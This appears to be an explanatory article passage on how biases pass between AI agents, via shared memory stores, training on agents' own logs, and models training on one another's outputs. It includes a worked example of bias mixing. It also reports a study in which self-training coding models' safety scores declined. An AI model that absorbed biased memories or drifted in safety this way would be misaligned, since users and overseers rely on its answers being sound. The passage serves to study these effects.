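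*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a bias can pass between agents through a shared memory. For each question, a DeepSeek model wrote four answers, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose which one to store. A later agent that consulted the stored answers also shifted towards longer answers. The effect was detectable even when the biased evaluator had chosen only 20% of the stored answers. It fell by 84% when a language model merged and summarised the stored answers.

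But this happened only with an older DeepSeek model. Liu found no effect with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro or, in a single run, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for citing authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The reported effect in all these cases is exactly zero, which is surprising because different memories would normally change an agent's answers at least slightly. Newer models may be resistant, but someone should repeat the test.

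Liu's experiment also covers only one handover. A runaway loop would require the later agent's answers to go back into the memory and make the next agent's answers even longer.

### Training on the agents' own logs

If a developer trains agents on logs of their own conversations, the agents also have an ML model loop. The bias can then enter the model's parameters and persist even if someone clears every agent's memory.

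Suppose single agents choose M about half the time, but their groups always settle on M. The groups' logs will consist mostly of Ms, and a model trained on them will probably choose M more often from the start. Testing single agents' first choices would then reveal a bias that it didn't reveal before. When the labels are interchangeable, the developer could prevent this by adding a copy of each log with the labels swapped. This is a prediction, because no study seems to have trained agents on the logs of a group with a known collective bias.

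Some evidence comes from individual models that train on their own output. Shao and colleagues followed two models that learned by solving coding tasks they had set themselves, and the models' safety scores declined over 200 training steps. Proskurina and colleagues found that the gender gap generally grew as a model trained on biographies it had written. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) points the other way, since repeating an "idempotent" step has no further effect.

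These results can be consistent if the gain varies between tasks. At a gain of 0.2, for example, all later rounds together add only a quarter as much bias as the first round.

Agents' output can also end up in the training data of other companies' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) studies developers who combine their original data with new text from everyone's models. A model can learn concepts missing from its own data, but the models can also become more alike on shared tasks.

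A simplified calculation shows how this would affect bias. Suppose one of four models has a bias of 8 percentage points, the others have none, and each model reproduces its training data exactly. The next version of each model is trained half on its old data and half on new text drawn equally from all four models, which has an average bias of 2 points. The biased model's successor then has a bias of 5 points, and the other successors have 1 point each. The average is still 2, but the largest difference between models has fallen from 8 points to 4. Mixing models from different companies would therefore protect a group less.
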